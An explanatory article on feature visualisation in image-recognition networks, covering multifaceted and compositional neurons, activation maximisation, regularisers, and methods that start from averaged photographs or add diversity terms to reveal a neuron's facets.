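# Neurons for facets and combinations of visual concepts, and how feature visualisation finds them

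## Neurons, facets, compositions and images made by optimisation

An image-recognition network takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs numbers, usually one for each kind of object in its training data. It computes these numbers using thousands of small intermediate units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Many neurons respond to things people have words for, such as curves, fur, wheels or faces. Some respond to several views or forms of one concept. For example, a neuron for shops may respond to a shop front and also to the shelves inside. Others respond to a combination of simpler concepts, such as windows above wheels.

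Researchers found many of these neurons by feature visualisation. A computer starts from an image of random noise and changes its pixels a little at a time until a chosen neuron fires strongly. A person then tries to work out from the image what the neuron detects. Much of the evidence that vision networks build complex concepts out of simpler ones comes from this method, but so do some of the doubts, because an image that excites a neuron can have more than one explanation.

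### What a neuron computes

Neurons come in layers. Each one takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and turns any negative total into zero:

a = max(0, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the outputs of the previous layer, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, c is the bias, and a is the neuron's activation, its output for a particular image. The step that removes negative totals is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. An earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes every neuron of a network called InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, in these terms. Much of what researchers know about single vision neurons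 comes from InceptionV1, which was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs labelled with 1,000 classes.

Most networks in this field are convolutional. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a curve detector works in the corner as well as in the middle. Each detector produces a grid of activations called a channel. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a network much like AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a 13 by 13 grid. All 169 positions in a channel share one detector, so researchers commonly treat the whole channel as one neuron and take the average or highest value in the grid as its activation. The last layer has no grid. Each of its neurons stands for one class, and the neuron's activation,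 called the logit, is the network's score for that class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

The usual summary of InceptionV1, given in Google Research's blog post *Feature Visualization* (2017), is that successive layers detect edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. This summary comes from looking at images for each layer in turn. It does not yet show that a given texture detector is a particular combination of specific edge detectors.

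The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most, which are called dataset examples. Researchers often look at the top nine. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) criticise this habit because all nine may belong to only one of the types of image that the neuron prefers.

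### Facets, mixtures and compositions

A multifaceted neuron responds to several distinct kinds of image that share a meaning, and each kind is called a facet. For example, the outside and the inside of a shop are two facets of a shop neuron. Channel 151 in the layer that Yosinski and colleagues examined is also multifaceted. It fires for the faces of humans, lions and a cat, although ImageNet has no class for faces.

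A polysemantic neuron, by contrast, responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle property shared by cats and cars, since the optimised images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Their glossary classes polysemantic neurons as multifaceted. It is more helpful here to call a neuron multifaceted only if its facets share a meaning, though people must then judge whether they do. Human and lion faces plainly belong to one concept, but it is less clear whether cat faces and cat legs do.

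Composition means building a response out of simpler concepts. A neuron that acts as a conjunction fires only when all of its parts are present. For example, a car neuron may fire only for windows above wheels. A neuron that acts as a union fires when any of its parts is present, as when a dog-head neuron fires for heads facing left and for heads facing right. A neuron may also add its parts with different weights, so that fur raises the activation a little and a snout raises it more. Every neuron computes a weighted sum, and the weights, the bias and the ReLU determine whether it behaves like a conjunction or a union.

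A direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, can also represent a concept. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) optimised an image for the sum of a neuron for black-and-white images and a neuron for mosaics, and got a black-and-white mosaic. They also tried random directions, which often looked interpretable, but less often than single neurons did.

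A circuit is a set of neurons or directions together with the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, a curve detector takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Each of these connections is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, and when the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve.

In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. InceptionV1 has a fairly pure car neuron in one layer, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues believe that this saves neurons. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Mixing dogs and cars in the same neurons does little harm as long as the two seldom appear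 in the same picture.

### Activation maximisation

The usual form of feature visualisation goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). In that paper, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named the method activation maximisation and tried it on small networks for handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to convolutional networks for ImageNet in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They thought the resulting class images were understandable, but Yosinski and colleagues later called them "slightly discernible".

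The method looks for the image

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − R(x)]

where x is an image, a(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron for that image, and R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty that is large for images unlike photographs. The argmax is the image for which the difference is greatest. Simonyan and colleagues used λ‖x‖² as the penalty, a constant times the sum of the squared pixel values. Erhan and colleagues had no penalty term and held the overall size of the pixel values fixed instead.

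No formula gives x* directly, so the computer climbs towards it. It starts from an image of random noise, runs it through the network, and calculates the gradient ∂a/∂x, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. It then takes a small step in the direction of the gradient, minus the gradient of the penalty, and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η (∂a/∂x − ∂R/∂x)

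The number η sets the step size. The calculation is much the same as the one used to train a network, except that it adjusts the image instead of the weights.

This kind of optimisation can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the best one. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran it nine times from different noise and were surprised to find that most runs produced roughly the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues report that this often happens. This consistency is useful when a neuron has one meaning, but it hides the other facets of a multifaceted neuron. Later methods try to reveal those facets by starting from averages of clustered photographs or by rewarding differences within a batch of images.

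The image also depends on which quantity is maximised. For class neurons, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit rather than the probability, because the probability of one class also rises when the scores of the others fall. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image made by maximising the logit of the "hartebeest" neuron is likely to excite the "impala" neuron strongly too, so it may not show what sets the hartebeest neuron apart.

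### Noise and regularisers

Without a regulariser, the image fills with fine-grained noise that strongly activates the neuron but doesn't look like anything recognisable. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune optimised images directly to raise the class probability. This quickly produced images that people could not recognise but the network classified with over 99.99% confidence. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer.

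The noise is mostly high-frequency, meaning that light and dark alternate rapidly from pixel to pixel. Nobody has fully explained why. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suspect the layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, because these add a checkerboard pattern to the gradient as it passes back through them. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively propose another cause, which could also be true. In the first layer, the five edge detectors for the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, and the five for the highest frequencies only 5.4. A second-layer neuron that draws on both may need much larger weights for the weaker high-frequency signals. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would change fine detail more strongly.

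The first remedies acted on fine detail directly. Simonyan's penalty on squared pixel values restrains only extreme pixels. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014), which aimed to reconstruct a photograph from a layer's activations, penalised total variation, a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalty favours patches of even colour. Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image slightly every few steps. Blurring and penalising total variation both reduce noise, but they also weaken genuine edges. Yosinski and colleagues chose their regularisers' settings largely by trial and error, running 300 random combinations and keeping four, each with its own style. They also found that too strong a penalty on pixel values made the optimisation fail altogether.

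In random movement, the computer shifts the image by a few pixels, turns it by a few degrees or rescales it slightly before each step. Noise that depends on an exact alignment of pixels then loses its effect on the neuron, but an eye or a wheel still activates it. This amounts to maximising the neuron's average activation over many slightly different versions of the image.

A third improvement changes the variables that the computer adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, its Fourier components. Each component can be written as x_f = s_f z_f, where s_f is the typical strength of that frequency in photographs, and the computer adjusts z_f instead of the pixels. By the chain rule, a plain gradient step in z_f with step size η then moves x_f by η s_f² times the gradient with respect to x_f. In photographs s_f falls off roughly as 1/f, so a component of ten times the frequency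 moves about a hundredth as far for the same gradient. Colours need similar treatment, because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training images and optimised along uncorrelated colour axes. Noise can still build up if the gradient points that way at every step, and the best possible image is the same. The new variables change how fast the computer climbs and which local peak it reaches, and the three were unsure how much of the benefit comes from each.

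Their full recipe ran for 2,560 steps. Each step moved the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again by up to 8 pixels. Versions of this recipe are still in everyday use. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with penalties on the size of pixel values and on total variation, and applies them to sparse features. These are the units that an added network learns when it re-expresses a layer as many rarely active parts.

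Researchers disagree about whether the recipe works on larger networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, say that it fails on modern architectures however many transformations one adds. They made images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and found far more high-frequency energy in them than in ImageNet photographs. To solve this, they fix the strength of every frequency at the ImageNet average and optimise only the phase, which determines how the waves line up. Yet Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used a simple Fourier recipe with 1,000 steps on a vision transformer and report red and black spots for the "ladybug" neuron. They concede that the transformer's images are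 more abstract and diffuse than those of convolutional networks. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since people who already know the neuron's name can easily accept a few red and black spots as a ladybug.

With a weak regulariser, the image depends almost entirely on the neuron, but much of it may be noise that the neuron never receives in practice. Strengthening the regulariser makes the image look more natural, but some of what it shows then comes from the regulariser. The extreme case is a learned prior, such as a diffusion model trained on photographs, which gives the most realistic images but makes it hard to tell which details are due to the neuron. Hand-made penalties can also mislead. A heavy blur would make a detector of fine texture look like a detector of smooth blobs, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns of such external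 biases in general.

Hand-made regularisers also do little to control the overall arrangement of an image. Nguyen and colleagues describe images for the "bell pepper" class with pieces of pepper scattered about the frame. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin and never the whole pepper, or a search that changes pixels one by one may produce more pieces more easily than one good pepper. The image alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is hard to tell from it whether a neuron needs its parts in a particular arrangement.

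### Why make images when photographs exist

If a neuron fires for a photograph of a bird on a branch, the cause may be the bird or the branch, and if most birds in the dataset sit on branches, more photographs will not help much to tell which. Optimising an image to activate the neuron separates the two, because adding something that merely tends to accompany the cause does not increase the activation. The *Feature Visualization* article gives several such cases from InceptionV1, including a neuron whose top photographs suggest baseballs but whose optimised image suggests stripes.

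Most of what appears in an optimised image is there because it made the neuron fire more, which isn't true of the photographs that activate the neuron most. Olah and colleagues say this of everything in an optimised image, which is slightly too strong because the regulariser and the starting noise also shape the image.

A dataset also covers only a small part of the space of possible images, so it may lack the one that would best reveal a neuron's preference. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies optimisation to a model that predicts brain activity. The optimised image activated the model's version of the face area, a brain region that responds to faces, about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. But the paper states explicitly that an image so far outside normal experience need not mean "face" in any ordinary sense.

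Dataset examples still have one large advantage over optimisation, because they can show what excites a neuron strongly, moderately and barely at all, whereas optimisation generally gives a single extreme. The top-ranked examples alone don't show this range. In the network of Yosinski and colleagues, one channel responds most to dog faces, and its top nine photographs all show dogs. The channel also responds to flowers on a blanket, which the optimised images partly reveal but the top nine photographs do not.

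### Two parts, three neurons

A small example makes the main difficulty exact. Let a and b now stand for two parts of an image, say wheels and windows, each with the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. Three simple formulas combine them differently:

| Parts in the image | Conjunction: max(0, a + b − 1) | Union: max(0, a + b) | Mutual inhibition: max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
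| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The conjunction neuron fires only when both wheels and windows are present. The union neuron fires for either part but most strongly for both, so its optimised image will also show wheels and windows together.

Better optimisation does not remove the problem. The two neurons have the same weights and differ only in their bias, which is −1 for one and 0 for the other. Their totals before the ReLU, a + b − 1 and a + b, differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient. Maximising this total, as Erhan and colleagues did, therefore produces the same image for both neurons if both runs start from the same noise and use the same regulariser. If the value after the ReLU is maximised instead, the gradients still agree wherever both neurons are active. Simonyan and colleagues remarked that a single one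 of their class images captured different aspects of how the class looks. Both a union of several views and a conjunction of them would produce such an image.

Mutual inhibition misleads in the opposite direction. Two intermediate neurons compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), and a third adds them. The sum is zero when both parts are present, so the best image shows only one. Which one depends on the starting noise. If the noise resembles wheels slightly more than windows, the gradient raises a (wheels) and lowers b (windows) until only wheels remain. A researcher who saw only that image would conclude that the neuron detects wheels. Repeating the optimisation from different noise might reveal the windows. Olah and colleagues found roughly this behaviour in InceptionV1, in neurons for dog heads that face left and right.

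So we can't tell a conjunction neuron from a union neuron using one optimised image that contains both parts. The top nine photographs don't help either if the dataset has plenty of pictures with both parts, because those pictures also activate the union neuron most. We can distinguish the two neurons by showing each part alone, since the conjunction neuron then gives 0 and the union neuron gives 1.

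Photographs from lower down the ranking sometimes include such cases. Otherwise someone has to make them. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built a system called MAIA that automates this. A language model that can also process images proposes what a neuron detects, generates or edits pictures to test the idea, and measures the activations. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes an experiment in which adding a bow tie to a picture of a human face increased a neuron's response. That result alone is consistent with a neuron that detects the conjunction of face and bow tie, one that detects either, or one that detects bow ties and ignores faces. Distinguishing among these requires testing a bow tie without a face, and the face without the bow tie.

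Real activations are seldom exactly 0 or 1, so it helps to compare the response to both parts together with the sum of the responses to each alone. In the table, the response to both parts is more than that sum for the conjunction (1 against 0), equal to it for the plain union (2 against 2), and less than it for mutual inhibition (0 against 2).

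## Class neurons for grocery stores and bell peppers

ImageNet's "grocery store" class includes photographs of shopfronts, cashiers and rows of fruit. A network that classifies them all correctly must give each a high score, so its class neuron for grocery stores has to be multifaceted. But an optimisation that starts from random noise isn't steered towards any one of these kinds of picture. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggested that different areas of the image then develop towards different facets. This would explain why earlier visualisations often mixed colours and scales, and why some contained ostrich heads without bodies. They therefore ran the optimisation several times for each neuron, starting each run from an average of similar photographs.

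Two papers from 2015 had come close to drawing each facet of a neuron separately. Yosinski and colleagues used a tool that displays the activations of every channel live while someone moves in front of a webcam. With it they studied a neuron that responds to human and animal faces, although the nine photographs that activated it most all showed people. The neuron kept firing when the size, pose or lighting of a face changed. The tool revealed several of the neuron's facets but could not draw a separate image of each.

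Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, did make separate images, by changing how the gradient travels back through the network. They used a network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. For a given image only some of these neurons fire, and the gradient passes back only through those:

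∂s/∂p = w M₇ W₇ M₆ W₆

Here s is the score of the class neuron, p is the output of the last convolutional layer, and w holds the weights into the class neuron. W₆ and W₇ are the weights of layers six and seven. M₆ and M₇ are masks, matrices with a one on the diagonal for each neuron that fires and zeros elsewhere. Wei and colleagues clustered photographs of a class by their activations in layer seven, then replaced the masks with ones that let the gradient through only the neurons that fire for one cluster. This gave them two styles of orange and two of pool table.

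They also restricted the gradient to one part of the picture at a time. For the "monastery" neuron, the optimisation then produced domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom, whereas for the "terrier" neuron it produced dog heads everywhere. The monastery neuron apparently depends on where the parts of the building are, which an image of scattered fragments would not show.

Nguyen and colleagues call this the first method for showing facets, but object that it showed only two per class. Wei and colleagues found three styles of Angora cat in much the same way, so the approach can show more than two.

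### Starting from averaged photographs

Nguyen and colleagues used a close relative of AlexNet, also with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The last three are called fc6, fc7 and fc8. The first two have 4,096 neurons each, and fc8 has the 1,000 class neurons. For one class neuron, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run all the training photographs of the class, about 1,300, through the network. Record the fc7 activations for each photograph, a list of 4,096 numbers called its code.
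2. Shorten each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most.
3. Place the photographs on a plane with t-SNE, a method that puts items with similar codes close together.
4. Divide the plane into k = 10 clusters with k-means. This method assigns every point to the nearest of ten centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.
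5. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation from this blurry mean image instead of from noise.

The method differs little from earlier ones apart from its starting image. The regularisers are small random shifts and a penalty on total variation. After each step that raises the activation, the computer runs 100 iterations of a smoothing procedure, which looks for a less noisy image close to the current one. Nguyen and colleagues judged that averaging 15 photographs worked better than averaging 1, 50, 100 or 200.

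A hidden neuron has no class, so they had to choose its photographs differently. From the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, they took the 1,000 that activated the neuron most, or patches of them if the neuron receives input from only part of the picture. The codes came from the neuron's own layer. In a convolutional layer, a code consists of the activations of all channels at one position, so a code in the third layer has 384 numbers. They also tried smaller selections, down to 25 photographs, but saw no improvement.

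The same paper also introduces centre-biased regularisation, which aims to reduce repeated fragments. These appear because a gradient step for the "ostrich" neuron both strengthens the ostriches already in the picture and starts new ones elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues had noticed that very heavy smoothing tends to leave one blurry object in the middle, so they began with heavy smoothing and reduced it over three phases of 150 steps each. During these phases, the canvas grew from 227 to 327 pixels across and the changes stayed near its centre. Another 30 steps sharpened only the centre, and a final 10 covered the whole image. For the "milk can" neuron, this produced a single can. The technique added little to images that started from averaged photographs, perhaps because most ImageNet photographs, and therefore their averages, have one object in the middle.

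### Produce, peppers and something underwater

The images for the grocery store neuron include rows of produce in different colours, a scene with a cashier, and the shopfront from the car park. Those for the bell pepper neuron differ mainly in colour, number and background. They show a single red pepper on white, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant or on a cutting board. The images for the "movie theater" neuron show the outside of the building by day and by night, and rows of seats facing a stage. Those for the "bow tie" neuron show a tie on a white background, one or two people wearing bow ties, and cats wearing them.

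These examples differ more than the word "facet" suggests. A shopfront and a row of oranges have almost no visible parts in common, so the grocery neuron must respond to either one. The bow tie images all contain a bow tie, so a neuron that responds to the tie and is unaffected by the wearer could produce the same set.

The network ranks "grocery store" only second for two of the grocery images, behind "custard apple" for one and "fig" for the other. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, many of which show rows of apples or artichokes and arguably belong in the classes for those foods. The grocery neuron evidently shares some inputs with the neurons for particular fruits. These images therefore show something that raises the grocery score, but not what distinguishes a grocery store from a pile of fruit.

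Nguyen and colleagues saw no noticeable facets in layers one and two. From layer three upward, the images differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the type of scene, such as a close-up of one ostrich's face versus a distant pair of ostriches. Yosinski and colleagues had seen a similar trend without using photographs. Their images from different random starts varied more in higher layers, with a large jump at the first fully connected layer.

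The finding about the lowest layers has held up less well. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, argue that changing the starting image is too weak a way to look for variety. Their example is complex cells in the brain's visual cortex, which respond to stripes of a certain orientation almost regardless of where the light and dark bands fall. In a realistic model of such a cell, every position gives more than 80% of the maximum response, but one gives slightly more than the rest. Activation maximisation tends to find that position, so the cell appears to need the stripes exactly there.

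Cadena and colleagues instead optimised several images at once, with a reward for making the two most similar images more different. They increased the reward as far as they could while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum. In an early layer of VGG-19, another ImageNet network, this made the two most similar images at least twice as different as before, and up to a hundred times as different for some neurons. One neuron responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position and orientation of the lines. Neurons in a network with random weights allowed much less variety, so training must have produced most of it. The early layers of a third network, ResNet-50, also showed less variety.

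So early neurons can respond to quite varied images. But a grid shifted by a few pixels differs much less from the original than a shopfront does from a row of oranges. The claim that facets become more distinct with depth may well be right, even if neurons in the lowest layers also have facets.

Hidden neurons in the fully connected layers gave stranger results. The optimised images for one neuron in fc6 look like a turtle merged with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues proposed that it detects "something underwater". But the top 1,000 photographs also included bells, human faces and trucks. Nguyen and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that estimates how much each part of a picture contributes to an activation. In all four optimised images they examined for this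 neuron, the part that contributed most was a circular pattern resembling goggles.

That suggests a simpler explanation, that the neuron may detect a certain kind of round shape shared by diving masks, bells and car wheels. Water may matter only because many photographs of such shapes were taken underwater. Photographs of open sea with nothing round in them would help to test this. Nguyen and colleagues did not settle the matter, but thought that such neurons might mix different concepts, stand for one abstract concept, or each carry a small part of concepts spread over many neurons. Their clusters might also have been impure, so that turtles and divers contributed to the same starting image.

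### Whether the facets come from the photographs

Every starting image is an average of similar photographs. Some of the final image's content certainly comes from those photographs, and perhaps the optimisation only sharpens what was already there. With centre-biased regularisation alone, the optimisation produced a milk can with no setting. When it started from a mean image with a blurry brown surface, it produced a milk can on a table. The second result is more realistic, but the table is not good evidence that the neuron responds to tables.

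This weakens one of the paper's larger conclusions, that networks learn the overall structure of each class and not just a few telling details. The same three researchers had inferred the opposite in 2014 from unrecognisable images. In 2016 they based the new conclusion on images with coherent objects in suitable surroundings. But the mean image supplies a layout and a colour scheme before the network has contributed anything, and centre-biased regularisation is designed to favour a single central object. Neither technique can show that the neuron itself requires that arrangement. The monastery images of Wei and colleagues are better evidence, because their content changed with the part of the picture.

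The objection does less damage to the claim that class neurons are multifaceted. We can test whether the grocery neuron fires for shopfronts without an optimised image, by showing the network photographs of shopfronts and measuring the activation. The training labels also make this response likely, because the network ranks the correct class among its top five for about 80% of photographs. The optimised images are meant to show which parts of those photographs matter, which they can do only if the optimisation moves away from its starting image.

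Nguyen and colleagues tested how far the starting image determines the result. They blended two photographs from different clusters of a class into eight intermediate mixtures and ran the optimisation from each. The optimisation usually settled on one facet, even from a half-and-half mixture, so the starting image did not fully determine the result. With ostriches, it produced either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on a grassy plain. It kept the colour scheme and general theme of the photograph but redrew the birds and changed their number.

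The class neuron itself does not force this choice. Its score is a weighted sum of the fc7 code plus a bias, s = w·φ + c, where φ is the code, w the weights and c the bias. The average of two codes therefore gets the average of their scores. Wei and colleagues also note that if two codes have the same highest-scoring class, a mixture of them does too. So the earlier layers, the regularisers or the path of the search must keep the two kinds of ostrich picture apart.

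In the series of blends for the "fishing reel" neuron, some starting images contained a fish lying on grass, and the optimisation added more fish instead of reels. The extra fish were not in the photograph, so they most likely appeared because fish raise the score for fishing reels. At the other end of the series, the starting image was a photograph of a distant fisherman against water and sky, and the optimisation turned it into a close-up of a reel. It produced the fisherman only from the third image onwards. Nguyen and colleagues had no explanation for this.

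With bell peppers, the optimisation also overrode its starting image, producing whole peppers from photographs of stuffed or cut ones. The starting image may have been too weak to keep the search near stuffed peppers, because they share their colours and shiny skin with whole ones. Whole peppers are also more common, which may make their peak easier to reach. The neuron may also give little weight to stuffing. The first two explanations concern the search rather than the neuron, so we cannot conclude from the missing image whether the neuron has a facet for stuffed peppers. Covering the stuffing in real photographs and measuring the change in activation would be a more direct test.

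The clearest cases in which the result did not come from the starting photographs are in fc6. One neuron there fired strongly for photographs of white photocopiers, trucks and dogs, and the optimisation turned even the photocopier and the truck into something like a yellow dog. Optimising the underwater neuron from averaged human faces or cars also produced a turtle with goggles. However, the yellow dog does not explain why photocopiers activated the first neuron. If that response is a separate facet, the method missed it, as random starts would have.

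The photographs therefore seem to influence where the search ends and to supply much of the colour and setting, while the network can replace the objects. But even a new object can be misleading. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes an experiment with InceptionV1 that started from a photograph of an iguana and raised the score for "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph inhibited most. The iguana acquired features of a school bus, although the network had found nothing like one in the original. Such an image shows how to raise the score from a given starting point, but an observer can easily mistake the added features for something the neuron already responded to in the photograph. This mistake is less likely with Nguyen and colleagues' method because their photographs come from the right class or already activate the neuron.

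*Feature Accentuation* also proposes keeping the result closer to its starting photograph by subtracting a penalty from the objective for the distance between the two images' activations in some layer. Without the penalty, the results come to resemble ordinary feature visualisations. Nguyen and colleagues had tried something similar with fc7 codes and seen no improvement. This may be due to the choice of layer, since *Feature Accentuation* reports distorted images from penalties in late layers and good ones from penalties in early layers.

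Another problem is that the algorithm forms the clusters without using the neuron's weights. Two photographs with codes φ₁ and φ₂ get the same score whenever w·(φ₁ − φ₂) = 0, so codes of 4,096 numbers can differ in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. PCA keeps the directions in which the photographs vary most, whether or not they affect the neuron. Cats and people in bow ties may fall into separate clusters because their codes differ in ways that matter for other classes. The algorithm would then show several facets for a bow tie neuron that has only one. Multiplying each number in the code by its weight before clustering would tie the clusters more closely to the neuron.

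Wei and colleagues offer some evidence that doesn't depend on clusters or starting photographs. They switched off a random half of the neurons in fc6 and fc7 and then optimised from random images. Different random masks produced different poses, species, layouts or scales of the same class, and the choice of mask affected the style more than the choice of starting image did. They used a regulariser that pulls small patches of the image towards patches of real photographs, but it was the same for every mask and so can't explain the differences. The experiment's weakness is that switching off half of these neurons changes the network somewhat, so an image that is among the best for the masked network may not be among the best for the full one.

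The algorithm doesn't determine how many facets a neuron has. Nguyen and colleagues set k = 10 by hand, so it returns ten images whether there are three facets or thirty. They also noted that the largest cluster might be the most typical one or one that k-means had failed to divide. They left the true number of facets as an open question. *Feature Visualization* later credited their approach with only "limited success". In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues said the same of methods for making images more varied in general, and asked how different two images should be and by what measure. For example, whether red and yellow peppers are separate facets depends on whether the measure includes colour.

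## Neurons that respond to balls, dog fur, and cats with cars

Averaged photographs steer the optimisation towards different facets, but some of what appears in the resulting images comes from the photographs themselves. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert looked for facets without photographs by optimising several images for the same neuron at once and penalising resemblance between them. One InceptionV1 neuron that had seemed to detect dog heads turned out to respond mostly to fur. Optimising for another neuron produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

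### Several images at once

The penalty compares images by their Gram matrices, an idea from style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. The Gram matrix of an image has one entry for every pair of channels in a layer:

G_ij = Σ_{x,y} h_i(x, y) · h_j(x, y)

Here h_i(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y). The entry G_ij is large if channels i and j both fire strongly at the same positions, and the diagonal entry G_ii measures how strongly channel i fires overall. The matrix therefore records which features are present and which coincide, but not where they are, because the sum runs over all positions.

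The diversity term adds up the similarities between all pairs of images a and b, with a minus sign:

C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} vec(G_a) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

The operation vec writes a matrix as one long list of numbers. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. The computer maximises this term together with the neuron's activation for every image.

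Suppose a layer has one channel for fur and one for eyes, and each outputs 1 wherever it fires. An image with fur on the left and an eye on the right has the list (1, 0, 0, 1). Swapping the two sides gives the same list, so the similarity is 1 and the computer gains nothing from the swap. An image with fur on both sides has the list (2, 0, 0, 0), and its similarity to the first is 2/(√2 · 2), or about 0.71. The computer therefore gains by replacing the eye with more fur, unless that lowers the activation too much.

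### Dog fur and balls

Neuron 143 is in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, where parts of objects begin to appear. Its ordinary optimised image has eyes and only downward-curving edges, which suggests the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that the neuron responds mostly to fur texture. They checked this against dataset examples, which broadly agreed and included a spoon textured and coloured like dog fur.

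The spoon is good evidence because it has the texture without the dog. The images without eyes are weaker evidence. They show that the neuron can fire without eyes, but the diversity term favours varied images even if they activate the neuron less, so eyes may still increase its activation. Covering the eyes in photographs of dogs and measuring the change in activation would show by how much.

Feature visualisation of neuron 9 in layer mixed5a produced several types of ball. The neuron is clearly multifaceted if we go by meaning, since footballs, golf balls and tennis balls look different but belong to one concept. But they are all round, and a detector of round objects with a regular surface might produce the same images. Testing the neuron on photographs of oranges would help distinguish the two explanations.

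Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had two reservations about the diversity term. It can introduce unrelated things, such as eyes, and it can make images differ in unnatural ways. The ball neuron's images, for example, did not separate footballs from golf and tennis balls as clearly as one might want. The three thought that clustering photographs, as Wei and colleagues did, could separate facets more naturally, but might be less help in predicting how the network behaves on other data. The first reservation matters little for the fur neuron, because the eyes in its images appeared without the diversity term and disappeared with it.

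### What counts as a different image

The diversity term ignores position, so it cannot reveal that a neuron tolerates a pattern anywhere in view. Cadena and colleagues measured difference in another way, which is why they found such neurons in VGG-19. They maximised

L = Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ min_{i,j} d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where P(xᵢ) is the probability of an image according to a model of natural images, α and λ are weights, and d is the distance between two images' activations in the preceding layer, compared position by position. Shifting a grid by a few pixels changes these activations, so it counts as a difference.

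They maximised the smallest distance between images because maximising the average can miss some of what a neuron responds to. For a neuron that responds to stripes at any position, the average distance is greatest when half the images have stripes at one position and half at the opposite one, with none in between. Maximising the smallest distance spreads the images evenly across positions. The diversity term, which sums over all pairs, can have a similar weakness when facets blend gradually into one another.

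With this method, Cadena and colleagues distinguished texture detectors, which respond to a pattern anywhere in their receptive field, from shape detectors, which respond only when the pattern is in a certain place but tolerate small deformations. They optimised an image twice as large as a neuron's receptive field so that every crop the size of the field would activate the neuron. This worked for texture detectors, but the activation of shape detectors dropped substantially. Neurons that stayed more active across the crops tended to tolerate deformations less. Hardly any early neurons in ResNet-50 behaved like texture detectors, although the two networks classify ImageNet about equally well.

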